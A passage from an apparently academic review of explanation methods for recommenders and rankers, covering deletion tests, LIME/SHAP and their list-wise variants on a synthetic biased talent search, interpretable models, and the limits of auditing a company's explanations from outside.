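A more demanding test is to explain why one item ranks above another, as in the comparison of job A with job B. In *Why This, Not That?*, Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) searched for the items in a user's history whose removal would swap the two. In their example, the recommender puts *Alien* above *Braveheart* for a made-up user, and removing *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil* reverses the order. Three other science-fiction films in the history, including *Apollo 13*, have much less influence, so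 "because you like science fiction" would be too broad an explanation. The best method for each combination of recommender and dataset found a reversal for 77% to 92% of users. For those users, it had to remove between 7 and 24 items on average.

Many of these reversals depended on deleting very popular items. When the researchers excluded the most popular 15% of items from the explanations, the share of users with a reversal fell from 87% to 24% for matrix factorization on music. Deleting popular items causes reversals because it makes the user's history unusual, which can shift all her recommendations at once, so it may reveal little about any particular one. Few people who love blockbusters have never seen *Star Wars* or *Titanic*, and a ranker's response to such a history may not be a good guide to its response to real ones. An explanation such as "If you had not watched *Titanic*" could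 pass the deletion test but be meaningless to the user.

Results also vary with the test. In *From Top-1 to Top-K*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) retested eleven explanation methods under common rules, with six recommenders and three datasets. Some methods score every item in a user's history, and others return a fixed set to delete. The balance between changing the recommendations and deleting few items depended heavily on the method and the setting, particularly for methods that return a set. The study did not include SPINRec, so it cannot confirm SPINRec's lead. One of its measures at least partly addresses the missing comparison with random items by first deleting the items that an explanation ranks as least important. If the recommendation also falls quickly in this test, the explanation has not separated strong reasons from weak ones.

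The largest gap is in testing explanations written as text. Deletion tests need an explanation that names items, features or evidence a researcher can remove. "Because you enjoy atmospheric fantasy" names a theme, so someone has to decide which of the user's books count as atmospheric fantasy before deleting anything.

### Shielded RecRL: protecting the ranker

Tiwari and Chauhan's system, Shielded RecRL, uses a small language model called TinyLlama to write text of this kind. The "shield" is the frozen recommender, which keeps the two components separate. Tiwari and Chauhan write that explanations must be faithful, but the system doesn't enforce this. Neither their measures nor the reward for length, keywords and grammar compares the text with the recommender's reasons.

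In one example, the system recommends *The Name of the Wind* to a reader of the *Mistborn* novels and cites the detailed magic and world-building in both. The recommender received no description of either work, so the magic could have affected the recommendation only indirectly, if readers who like it tend to choose the same books. *Mistborn* could have influenced the recommendation as an entry in the reader's history, which could be tested by removing it from the history and running the recommender again.

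The reported 22.5% increase in clicks doesn't fill the gap because it comes from a simulation that assumes attractive explanations earn clicks. Tiwari and Chauhan calculated the probability of a click from the recommender's score plus a bonus for how well the explanation appeals to the user's preferences. A simple template increased simulated clicks by 8.9% and the language model without extra training increased them by 15.6%, so the extra training added about seven percentage points to this measure of persuasion.

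The researchers also read 500 explanations and found invented details about the book in 8% and the wrong genre in 3%. These errors are worth counting, but an explanation without them could still misstate the recommender's reasons. When the researchers removed the limit on how far training could change the language model, the average reward rose from 0.55 to 0.70, but the explanations became repetitive and full of keywords. This suggests that a generator can easily score well on this reward without explaining anything.

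### CIRR: penalising evidence that doesn't matter

*CIRR* (Sun, 2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and changes the ranker to meet the explanation requirements. It retrieves 20 pieces of evidence for a recommendation, such as past purchases and product attributes. The ranker uses them to score the item, and a small language model writes an explanation that cites them by number. Because both use the same evidence, the explanation can at least cite something that was available to the ranker.

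During training, CIRR adds two penalties. One is the share of the 20 pieces that the explanation fails to cite. The other applies when removing the most important piece lowers the item's score by less than 0.2:

penalty = max(0, 0.2 − drop in the score).

In Sun's example, CIRR recommends a lens adapter to someone who owns a Canon camera. Removing the record that the two are compatible lowers the score by 0.31, so there is no penalty. A drop of only 0.05 would incur a penalty of 0.15. Sun multiplies the penalty by 0.5 and then by 0.05, so it would add only 0.00375 to the total that training minimizes and may have little effect.

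The second penalty has a more basic flaw. CIRR picks the most important piece of evidence by its attention weight in the ranker, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether the explanation cites that piece. It would be the same if the explanation left out the compatibility record. The formula encourages the ranker to depend on its evidence. Only the first penalty ties the explanation's text to the evidence, and it pushes the explanation to cite every piece, important or not.

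Attention weights are also a doubtful measure of how much each piece of evidence matters. In a deletion test on Amazon's automotive products, *Attention Is Not the Only Choice* (2024) found that removing evidence chosen by its counterfactual method lowered the predicted score more than removing evidence chosen by attention. Sun lists the reliance on attention as a limitation and suggests removing each piece of evidence in turn as a more principled but slower alternative.

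CIRR therefore enforces faithfulness in part, and Sun tries to measure it. The explanations cited 87% of the retrieved evidence, compared with 71% for a similar system without the penalties. But 87% of 20 is about 17 citations, far more than the four in the lens-adapter example, and an explanation that cites nearly everything does not help a reader find what mattered. A second test removes the key evidence and measures the drop in an F1 score for agreement between explanation and recommendation. The drop was 0.82 for CIRR and 0.65 for the other system. Sun gives no formula for this score and describes it as the counterpart of the training penalty, so CIRR had been trained on a version of the test. Fifty people also rated CIRR's explanations 4.3 out of 5 for trustworthiness, which measures plausibility.

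A better version of the penalty would remove a piece of evidence that the explanation cites, then put it back and remove a piece that isn't cited. If the lens adapter's score fell by 0.31 without the compatibility record and barely changed without an uncited piece, the citation would identify evidence that affected the ranking. If both removals lowered the score by about 0.3, the citation wouldn't explain why the adapter came first.

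## Feature attributions for ranked lists: the biased talent search

LinkedIn's CrystalCandle and the hotel recommender FIRE both build their sentences from feature attributions, the numbers that divide a model's result among its inputs, so errors in those numbers carry over into the text. The two best-known attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, explain models that output a single number, such as a credit score. A ranker's score is also a single number, so engineers can apply either method unchanged. But people reading a ranked list usually want to know why one candidate came above another, and a feature that gave everyone a high score doesn't explain the difference.

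### LIME and SHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a surrogate model around a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, keeping some features and replacing others, and runs the original model on all of them. It then chooses the simple model g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The sum covers all the altered copies z. For each copy, f(z) is the original model's score and g(z) is the surrogate's. The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original case, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity in the surrogate. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum, g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ, where zⱼ is 1 if the copy keeps feature j and 0 if it doesn't. The weights w₁ to wₘ are the attributions.

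SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players of a game. Here the players are features. Suppose the model receives the true values of only some features, a group S, and substitute values for the rest. Adding the true value of feature j changes the output by some amount, which is j's marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value of j is its average marginal contribution over all the groups that don't already include it:

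φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here m is the number of features, |S| is the number in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when it receives only that group. The factor in the first brackets gives every group size the same total weight. Another way to get the same average is to reveal the features in random order many times and record how much the output changes when j is revealed. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between the model's actual output and its output when every feature has a substitute value.

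With five features, each one has 16 groups to join. With 46 there are about 35 trillion, so SHAP has to estimate the average from a sample. As Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2025), in *RankSHAP*, explain, a popular approximation called KernelSHAP extends LIME's formula. For a copy that keeps k of the m features, it sets

π(z) = (m − 1) ÷ [ C(m, k) × k × (m − k) ]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m. With five features, a copy that keeps one or four gets a weight of 0.2, and a copy that keeps two or three gets about 0.07.

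### A score of 8 and the order of three candidates

Suppose a recruiter's ranker uses the formula

score = 5 × degree + 1 × experience

and all three candidates have a degree (degree = 1). Their experience is 3, 2 and 1, so they score 8, 7 and 6. If 0 is the substitute for both features, SHAP attributes 5 points of the first candidate's score to her degree and 3 to her experience. This is correct for the score. But an explanation module that turned it into "Ranked first mainly because of her degree" would be wrong, because the candidate in last place has a degree too.

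LIME makes the same mistake here, even though its surrogate can copy this simple formula exactly.

The attributions also depend on the substitute values. If these come from a population in which half the people have degrees, the degree's share is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5. If they come from the three candidates, it is 0. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2019 study of search rankers that found that attributions for the same query correlated little when the substitutes changed. Taking the substitutes from the competing candidates solves the problem in this example but not in general, because a feature can change a candidate's score by a lot without moving her past anyone, or change it slightly and decide first place.

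Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, therefore apply SHAP to the whole list. They make two changes. When they hide a feature, they replace it with the same substitute value for every candidate at once, so that it can no longer separate them. And instead of a score, they measure how far the resulting order agrees with the original one, usually with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

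Suppose the order changes from A, B, C to A, C, B. Of the three pairs, A–B and A–C keep their order and B–C is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. Tau is 1 for an unchanged list and −1 for a fully reversed one.

In the recruiter's example, hiding everyone's degree lowers all the scores by 5 and leaves tau at 1. Hiding everyone's experience produces a three-way tie, which gives a tau of 0 if tied pairs count as neither concordant nor discordant. Hiding both also gives 0. The degree contributes 0 − 0 = 0 when it is revealed first and 1 − 1 = 0 when it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0 and experience's is 1.

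Besides Kendall's tau, the method can measure changes near the top of the list or the position of a single candidate, and a feature that matters for one of these measures may not matter for another.

### Two rankers that differ over a university

To test the method, Heuss and colleagues invented two rankers for a talent search, one of which discriminates by university. Heuss's doctoral thesis, *Responsible Advice-Giving Systems* (2025), reprints the study's 2025 conference version, which changed some of the numbers.

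Both rankers first convert a candidate's grade to a scale from 0 to 1, using the grading scheme of her university, and add it to her scores for skills and experience. If she doesn't meet the job's requirements, they multiply the total by 0.25. The biased ranker also multiplies the total by 0.9 for graduates of one disfavoured university, and it exempts graduates of a favoured university from the 0.25 penalty. The 2024 flow chart used harsher factors, 0.7 instead of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.25. The table applies the 2025 rules to five of the invented candidates.

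| Candidate | Experience | Skills | Grade (0 to 1) | University | Meets requirements | Unbiased score | Biased score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | Ordinary | Yes | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 | Ordinary | Yes | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | Ordinary | No | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.87 | Disfavoured | Yes | 2.37 | 2.13 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.87 | Favoured | No | 0.57 | 2.27 |

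In a search that returns A, B, C and D, the unbiased ranker puts D first and the biased one puts her third. (An appendix to the thesis lists her first, but the rules and Heuss's own discussion put her third.) If E replaces D, the unbiased ranker puts E third and the biased one puts E first. If the search returns only A, B and C, the two rankers give identical scores, so nobody could detect the bias from the results.

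Both rankers use the university because they need it to interpret the grades, so an explanation that only listed the university among the important features would not distinguish the two rankers. Heuss makes this point about feature selection, which identifies important features without measuring how important each one is.

List-wise masking does distinguish them. The next table shows the results for the search with D when all four candidates are given the same university, for each of the five universities in the simulation. These results follow from the published rules.

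| University given to all four | Biased ranker (original order A, B, D, C) | Tau | Unbiased ranker (original order D, A, B, C) | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | D, A, B, C | 0.33 | D, A, B, C | 1 |
| Favoured | D, A, B, C | 0.33 | D, A, B, C | 1 |
| Disfavoured | D, A, B, C | 0.33 | D, A, B, C | 1 |
| German | A, D, B, C | 0.67 | A, D, B, C | 0.67 |
| Dutch | D, A, B, C | 0.33 | D, A, B, C | 1 |
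| Average | | 0.40 | | 0.93 |

Hiding the university lowers the biased ranker's agreement with the original order by 0.60, and the unbiased ranker's by only 0.07. Each drop is the university's marginal contribution to the group containing all four other features. RankingSHAP averages it with the university's contributions to the other 15 possible groups.

The other groups can matter a lot. In the search with A, B and C, hiding only the requirements changes nothing, because C's unpenalized score of 2.07 is still the lowest. If the grades are also hidden, C overtakes B on skills and experience, and tau falls to 0.33. Revealing the requirements then puts C back in last place and restores tau to 1, so the requirements contribute 0.67 to this group. Hiding one feature at a time would not have shown this effect, just as deleting one of two interchangeable films from a viewer's history can leave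 a recommendation unchanged.

### Why explaining D's score hides the bias

Ordinary SHAP, which Heuss calls PointwiseSHAP, explains each candidate's score separately. It failed to reveal the bias against D, and the published rules suggest why. If we replace only D's university, again trying all five, her score rises from 2.13 to 2.37 with the ordinary or the favoured university. But the German scheme runs from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), so her excellent 3.6 becomes nearly a fail and her score drops to 1.63. The Dutch scheme runs from 6 to 10, so her grade is below the minimum. Her average over the five universities is between 1.9 and 2.0, depending on how the ranker treats a grade off the scale.

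Since this is lower than her actual 2.13, SHAP would attribute an increase in her score to the disfavoured university in this comparison. That is arithmetically correct, because her university's grading scheme suits her grade. But her competitors' grading schemes suit their grades too, and only her university carries a penalty.

Heuss compared RankingSHAP and PointwiseSHAP with Greedy on five searches using the biased ranker. Greedy selects up to two features, each time adding the one that best restores the original order.

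| Search | Expected result | RankingSHAP | PointwiseSHAP | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some candidates don't meet the requirements | Requirements matter | Yes | Yes | No, it selected only the university |
| All candidates meet the requirements | Requirements hardly matter | Yes | No | Yes |
| One candidate from the disfavoured university | University matters more than in the first search | Yes | No | Yes, according to Heuss |
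| One unqualified candidate from the favoured university | University matters and requirements hardly do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Candidates with different grading schemes | University matters more than in the first search | Yes | No | No |

It is doubtful that Greedy deserves credit for finding the university bias in the third search, because it had also selected university in the first search, where nobody came from a favoured or disfavoured one. Greedy doesn't measure how much a selected feature matters, so selecting university again doesn't show that it matters more. In the 2024 version, which used slightly different candidates and a harsher penalty, Heuss and colleagues reported that Greedy missed this bias.

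RankingSHAP can also explain a single candidate's position. For D, it identified her university as the cause of her unfair treatment. In the second search, it showed the recruiter that B was last because of her skills but had good grades in her favour. PointwiseSHAP, by contrast, gave similar values for all three candidates.

RankingSHAP matched every expectation, but its designers wrote them. Heuss acknowledges that the expectations are subjective and that the data are synthetic and include few searches. She also charts the attributions for the unbiased ranker and suggests that such comparisons could help a company choose the less biased of two models. She doesn't assess how well each method helps with that choice.

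A large attribution for the university does not prove discrimination, either. The last search includes three qualified graduates: a German with a 1, an American with a 3.0 and a Dutch graduate with an 8. Both rankers put them in that order, with the unqualified C last. Giving everyone the ordinary university reverses the top three and lowers tau from 1 to 0, a bigger drop than any in the search with D. The university matters here because the grades can't be interpreted correctly without it. An auditor who saw only the attribution would have to find out what the ranker was using the university for.

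This example also involves an impossible candidate, with a grade of 8 from a university where the maximum is 4. Heuss lists this as a limitation of SHAP, which assumes that features are unrelated and can create unrealistic cases when they aren't. The attribution then depends partly on how the ranker responds to candidates who could not exist.

### Tests on LambdaMART

Working rankers seldom have rules that are so easy to read. Heuss also tested the explanation methods on a ranker trained with LambdaRank, which adjusts a model to put relevant results near the top. The model consists of many decision trees, and training such trees with LambdaRank is usually called LambdaMART. She used two search datasets, MQ2008, with 800 queries and 46 features per document, and MSLR-10k, with 10,000 queries and 136 features per document.

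She had no known rules to compare the explanations against, so she used two checks similar to Barkan and colleagues' tests on users' histories. The preservation check keeps only the features that an explanation ranks highest, which should leave the order nearly intact. The deletion check replaces those features, which should disrupt the order.

When Heuss kept only the ten features that RankingSHAP ranked highest, tau was about 0.7 on MQ2008 and 0.6 on MSLR-10k. When Heuss removed those ten instead, tau fell below 0.2 on MQ2008 and below 0.4 on MSLR-10k. RankingSHAP did better than every other method in the deletion check. Greedy beat it in the preservation check, as Heuss expected, because Greedy chooses features to maximize what that check measures.

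These results show that the ten features matter, but also that a list of ten leaves a lot out. A tau of 0.7 means that 15% of document pairs are in the wrong order, and 0.6 means 20%. These error rates are for ten reasons, which is already more than most people would read on a job board.

In the 2024 version, Heuss and colleagues instead estimated the true list-wise Shapley values from a sample of 65,536 combinations of feature groups and substitutes, then checked how far each method misplaced the three most important features. The table gives the average number of places each method was off.

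| Method | MQ2008 (46 features) | MSLR-10k (136 features) |
|---|---|---|
| RankingSHAP | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| RankLIME, a list-wise form of LIME | 1.2 | 13.2 |
| SHAP, averaged over the top five documents | 2.7 | 24.1 |
| LIME, averaged over the top five documents | 10.9 | 13.4 |
| Random | 21.1 | 66.9 |

The comparison favours RankingSHAP because the "true" values are the ones that RankingSHAP estimates. It shows that a smaller sample is enough to find the leading features, and that explaining scores gives different results from explaining the order. It can't show that list-wise Shapley values are the right definition of importance. When all 136 features were ranked, even RankingSHAP misplaced them by 26 places on average, so its order for the minor ones is unreliable.

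### RankSHAP and the choice of what to measure

Chowdhury and colleagues also apply Shapley values to whole lists, but their method, RankSHAP, measures change with NDCG, a standard score for search results. NDCG divides each document's relevance by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides that total by the total for the best possible order. When the documents have no relevance labels, RankSHAP can infer relevance from the ranker's own scores.

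Unlike Kendall's tau, NDCG gives more weight to the top of the list. In a list of ten, swapping any two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.96. For the same gap in relevance, swapping the first two changes NDCG about 31 times as much as swapping the last two. NDCG makes sense for web search, where users care mostly about the top results. But if a recruiter interviews the first five applicants, the boundary between fifth and sixth place matters most, and neither measure gives special weight to it.

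The two groups also disagree about whether RankingSHAP has the four properties that uniquely define Shapley values, one of which is that the attributions add up to the total change. Heuss and colleagues state that it inherits all four. Chowdhury and colleagues restate the properties for rankings and conclude that it has none of them. However, Chowdhury and colleagues analyse a surrogate fitted to reproduce an order, while Heuss and colleagues feed tau into SHAP as though it were a model's output. Exact Shapley values computed that way do add up to the total change in tau. They don't add up to a change in NDCG, which RankingSHAP was not designed to explain.

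Chowdhury and colleagues explained search rankings for 250 queries from each of two collections, treating words as features. They scored each document by adding up the attributions of the words it contained, using only the top seven words, and sorted the documents by this score. They measured fidelity as Kendall's tau between this order and the ranker's. The table shows the results for a ranker based on the language model BERT, with queries from MS MARCO, a collection of Bing searches. EXS is an earlier adaptation of LIME that adds up explanations for the top documents.

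| Method | 10 documents | 20 documents | 100 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| EXS | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| RankLIME | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

RankSHAP is ahead throughout, and according to the paper, its lead over the best alternative averages 25.78% across all rankers and collections. Still, a fidelity of 0.59 for ten documents means that about nine of the 45 pairs are in the wrong order, and with 100 documents, about 30% of pairs are. All 12 of RankSHAP's figures for the rankers BERT and T5 are identical in the two collections to two decimal places. This is unlikely to be chance and may be a copying error, so the figures for the second collection only weakly support those for the first.

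The test can also mishandle words that make the ranker move a document down. Revealing such a word helps to restore the original order, so both RankSHAP and RankingSHAP, as their papers define them, can give it a positive attribution. The test then adds that positive number to the document's score and moves the document up. Low fidelity may partly reflect this misuse of the attributions, as well as errors in them.

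Chowdhury and colleagues also ran a user study with 30 participants. Each saw ten sets of five short passages, with bar charts of the attributions from a randomly chosen method. They had to put the passages in the ranker's order and guess the search query. A language model rated how close each guess was to the real query, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Agreement with the ranker's order (tau) | Similarity of the guessed query |
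|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| EXS | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| RankLIME | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| RankSHAP | 0.56 | 0.69 |

This is better evidence than ratings of helpfulness, such as those LinkedIn collected for CrystalCandle, because participants had to predict what the ranker did. Participants given random attributions still scored 0.23, so some of the success came from reading the passages. The paper reports a 19.1% improvement over the strongest alternative in the ordering task, but that figure matches the comparison with RankLIME (0.56 ÷ 0.47). The gain over RankingSHAP is 7.7%. That difference of 0.04 is one more correct pair in every five sets of passages, and with about 60 sets per method it could easily be due to chance. The lead in guessing the query is larger, at 19%.

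Earlier work had found that a single surrogate could be too simple for a search ranker, which may combine several kinds of relevance, such as exact word matches, similar meaning and how close together the words appear. *Listwise Explanations for Ranking Models Using Multiple Explainers* (Lyu and Anand, 2023) proposed MULTIPLEX, which combines several simple rankers to explain the whole list, and reported 37% to 54% higher fidelity than existing methods. The gain is relative, so it doesn't show how faithful the explanations became. An increase from 0.30 to 0.45, for example, would be a 50% improvement but still leave many pairs in the wrong order.

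The choice of features can also limit an explanation. In *Listwise Explanation of Embedding-Based Rankings via Semantic Chunk Grouping*, Kim, Yoo and Kwak (2026) point out that many newer rankers represent whole sentences and passages, while many list-wise explanations still divide the credit among single words. Their method groups related passages from different documents into one feature and hides the whole group at once. For résumés, this might mean hiding every description of hospital work instead of the word "hospital".

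### How an explanation can score well and miss the discrimination

Fidelity is an average over pairs of candidates, and discrimination may affect only a few of those pairs. In the search with A, B, C and D, a surrogate that puts qualified candidates first and sorts them by skills produces the order A, D, B, C, while the biased ranker's order is A, B, D, C. Five of the six pairs agree, so the surrogate's fidelity is 0.67, higher than any of RankSHAP's results in the main comparison. Yet the surrogate doesn't use the university. It places A above D, as the biased ranker does, but because A has slightly better skills, whereas the biased ranker put her ahead only because of the penalty.

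The problem gets worse as the list grows. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 10 of them went to the disfavoured university. Only 2% of all pairs include one of the 10. An explanation that got all of those pairs wrong and the rest right would still have a fidelity of 0.96.

A better test for discrimination would be to calculate fidelity separately for pairs that include a disfavoured graduate, or to change only the university on otherwise identical applications. Both require the tester to already suspect that the university affects the ranking. RankingSHAP can help to identify which features to test, but tau for the whole list, like fidelity, can miss a bias that affects only a few candidates. With 1,000 applicants, moving 10 of them would barely change tau, so the university would get a small attribution. Explaining the positions of individual candidates, as Heuss did for D, avoids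 this problem but requires a separate calculation for each person. All of these tests are reliable only if whoever runs the ranker is honest about it.

### Rankers that people can read directly

One response to these difficulties is to do without the post-hoc explanation and use a ranker that is interpretable by design. A generalized additive model, or GAM, calculates a separate value for each feature and adds them up:

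score = f₁(experience) + f₂(skills) + f₃(grade) + …

Each function can be drawn as a curve that shows how many points a given value earns. The list of differences between A's and B's points explains why A ranks above B. A feature on which they are equal, such as a degree that both have, cancels out. If a GAM had learned the bias against D's university, the penalty of about 0.24 points could be read directly from the model, without sampling or substitute values.

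The usual objection is that such models predict less well. Chowdhury and colleagues report that engineers can compress ranking GAMs, which Zhuang and colleagues proposed in 2020, into short sets of straight-line segments with minimal loss of accuracy. But this refers only to the loss from simplifying an existing GAM. How much accuracy a GAM loses relative to an unrestricted ranker depends on how much the features interact.

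In the talent search, the features interact strongly. A 1 is the best grade in Germany and the worst passing grade at the American universities, so no single curve for grades could work for both. An engineer would have to convert the grades before feeding them to the GAM. That is easy when someone knows the grading schemes, but a complex ranker may depend on hundreds of interactions that nobody has identified. The exemption for the favoured university is also an interaction, since it applies only to people who don't meet the requirements. A simple GAM could only approximate it by giving points to all the university's graduates, including the qualified ones.

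In 2021, Leonhardt, Rudra and Anand proposed Select-And-Rank, a design for ranking text. One component chooses a few sentences from a document, and a second scores the document using only those sentences. The selection is therefore part of the decision, and an explanation that shows those sentences contains only text that the scoring component received. Leonhardt and colleagues found the design's accuracy competitive with that of other leading rankers.

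The selected sentences don't show how the second component turned them into a score, because it is an ordinary neural network. They also don't show why the first component selected them. The first component reads the whole document, so if it were applied to résumés, it could learn to select weaker sentences for graduates of a certain university. The university would then lower a candidate's score without appearing in any selected sentence, even though the explanation would show exactly what the second component had used.

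A GAM's curves can be equally uninformative if one of the inputs is itself obscure, like JobMatchAI's semantic similarity score.

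## What an outsider can prove from explanations alone

Heuss could check how her biased ranker treated candidate D because she had written the ranker and could rerun it. A rejected applicant has only the result and the company's stated reason. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the applicant to a guest outside a nightclub. The bouncer illegally turns the guest away because of his skin colour, but tells him that the club doesn't admit people in white shoes, which he is wearing.

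### Why one explanation is never enough

The guest can confirm that the reason applies to him and fits the decision. He can't show from this that the bouncer lied, because an honest bouncer who refuses everyone in white shoes would have made the same decision and given the same reason.

Le Merrer and Trédan prove that the same holds for software that makes yes-or-no decisions. They divide a model's inputs into those the company will admit to using and those it wants to hide. A dishonest company can make a decision using all the inputs, then find a second model that uses only the admissible ones and reaches the same decision about this person, and explain that model instead. Such a model always exists, because a rule could refuse this exact combination of admissible inputs and accept all others. Many less contrived models would also work. Each model that refuses the person can be paired with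 one that reverses all its decisions, so exactly half of all possible models that use only admissible inputs agree with any given decision.

The proof assumes conditions that make lying harder than it is in practice, such as complete explanations. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that users can't trust Facebook's advert notices. More precisely, a user can't verify a single notice on its own, though it may be true.

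### Incoherent pairs

A guest who is told he was refused entry for wearing white shoes has evidence against that explanation if he sees someone else in white shoes walk in. Le Merrer and Trédan define an incoherent pair as two inputs that have the same value for every admissible feature but receive different decisions. A model that used only the admissible features would give both inputs the same decision, so a single pair proves that something else affected the decision. Conversely, any model whose decisions depend on a hidden feature has at least one such pair.

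In one example, a club refuses a 62-year-old guest and gives his disguise as the reason, but admits a 49-year-old in the same disguise. If disguise and clothing are the only admissible features, the club must have used something else, in this case age.

The two guests have to match on all the admissible features, including those the bouncer didn't mention. If only the younger man was on the guest list, the disguise could still be the true reason for refusing the older one. A match on the stated reason alone is enough only if the explanation is a strict rule, such as "We refuse everyone in disguise." Few explanations on job boards are strict rules. For example, "Recommended for your matching skills" doesn't imply that other people with those skills would get the same recommendation.

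Outsiders also seldom know all the features a system uses. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a count of up to 893 features for adverts on Facebook. And a feature can have both a legitimate and an illegitimate use, like the university in Heuss's talent search, so changing it can alter a decision even when the system doesn't discriminate.

To estimate how hard the pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit Dataset, which describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each a good or bad risk. They treated four features as hidden. For each of 50 customers, they replaced the values of these features with those of each of the other 49 and checked whether the network's decision changed.

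| Hidden feature replaced | Pairs with different decisions | Pairs needed, as published | Pairs needed for 99% confidence, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.86% | 490 | 246 |
| Sex and status | 0.27% | 2,555 | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 368 | 327 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 301 | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 160 | 107 |

The last column is the number of pairs after which the chance of having found none is below 1%, if each pair is an independent trial:

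n = log(0.01) ÷ log(1 − share of pairs with different decisions)

Le Merrer and Trédan also say their counts are for 99% confidence, but the counts match the formula for 99.9%, with the figures for employment and age swapped. Their conclusion that one person would struggle to find a pair still holds after the correction, since even 107 pairs would require 214 loan applications. Giving a hidden feature random values worked better, changing 8.09% of decisions, but it can produce odd profiles that the company might recognize as fake.

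The numbers also depend on how selective the decision is. Suppose that anyone in the disfavoured group who succeeds would also have succeeded as a member of the favoured group. Le Merrer and Trédan's formula then simplifies to

share of incoherent pairs = favoured group's success rate × (1 − α)

where α is the disfavoured group's success rate divided by the favoured group's. A guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats an α below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. At exactly 0.8, 10% of pairs are incoherent if half the favoured group succeeds, so a tester needs 44 pairs for 99% confidence. If only 5% succeed, as might happen with a popular job, 1% of pairs are incoherent and she needs 459.

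A company can also limit the number of queries or block whoever sends them, as TikTok did with some of the researchers' sock puppets. Failing to find a pair does not show that the company is honest.

### When the decision is a position in a list

Le Merrer and Trédan say their logic does not carry over directly to recommenders, because recommending one item doesn't mean rejecting another. They do not work out a version for ranked lists, so the reasoning and numbers in the following example are not theirs. Suppose a tester sends a job board an application that deserves a score of 0.75, and the ranker secretly subtracts 0.03 from the scores of applicants over 50.

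| Test application | Other applicants' scores | Its score | Its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 | 0.80, 0.74, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.75 | 2nd |
| Aged 55, otherwise identical | 0.80, 0.74, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.72 | 3rd |
| Aged 35, a week later | 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.74, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.75 | 4th |

The applications in the top two rows are an incoherent pair because they differ only in age. The application in the last row fell further, but only because two stronger people applied in the meantime. Different ranks for the same profile are therefore incoherent only if the rest of the list stays the same.

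An outsider can't stop the pool of applicants on a live job board from changing between tests. She could submit two near-identical applications for the same vacancy, so that they face the same competitors, but a ranker that ignored the difference between them would give them equal scores and still put one above the other by some tie-breaking rule. A re-ranking stage that promotes variety might also push down the second application. She would have to send many pairs, randomly vary which application goes first and look for a consistent difference. This could produce good statistical evidence, but no single pair would be proof.

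Ranks can reveal a penalty that yes-or-no decisions would hide. If the employer interviewed everyone above 0.65, the penalty of 0.03 would not change whether this applicant got an interview, but it does change her rank. A penalty of 0.005 would still go unnoticed, because a score of 0.745 also puts her second.

### Pooling explanations

Applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they have received instead of creating test applications. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) calculate how many the applicants would need. The paper treats an explanation as a simple rule that is supposed to hold for people similar to one applicant, such as "Applicants with a nursing licence and five to seven years' experience are accepted." Others in the pool who fit that description can check whether the rule predicts their results.

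This requires several people in each region. If a region covers one applicant in 1,000, a pool of 10,000 contains about ten people from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the amount of data needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people in the smallest region.

An explanation can cover a tiny share of the data when a model uses many features. In one artificial example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the decisions are explained with linear rules like those LIME produces. For a point on the outer sphere, any such rule either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is one case in 19,683 with 10 features and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

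Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy. But their worst-case lower bound shows only that every auditing method is likely to fail on some model and some set of explanations. They accept that people could audit explanations of data with few features if each rule covers enough cases. The bound also assumes a random sample of people, so it doesn't limit a tester who designs her own pairs. The framework leaves out SHAP because a Shapley value doesn't specify a region in which it is supposed to hold.

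Even a successful audit of this kind would show only that the rules match the decisions, not that the model used the factors in the rules.

### Detecting altered explanations

Schneider and colleagues separate these two questions with two measures. Decision fidelity is how well a classifier can predict the decision from the input and the explanation. Explanation fidelity compares the reported attributions with those that a trusted method would give for the real model:

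explanation fidelity = 1 − |true attributions − reported attributions| ÷ |true attributions|

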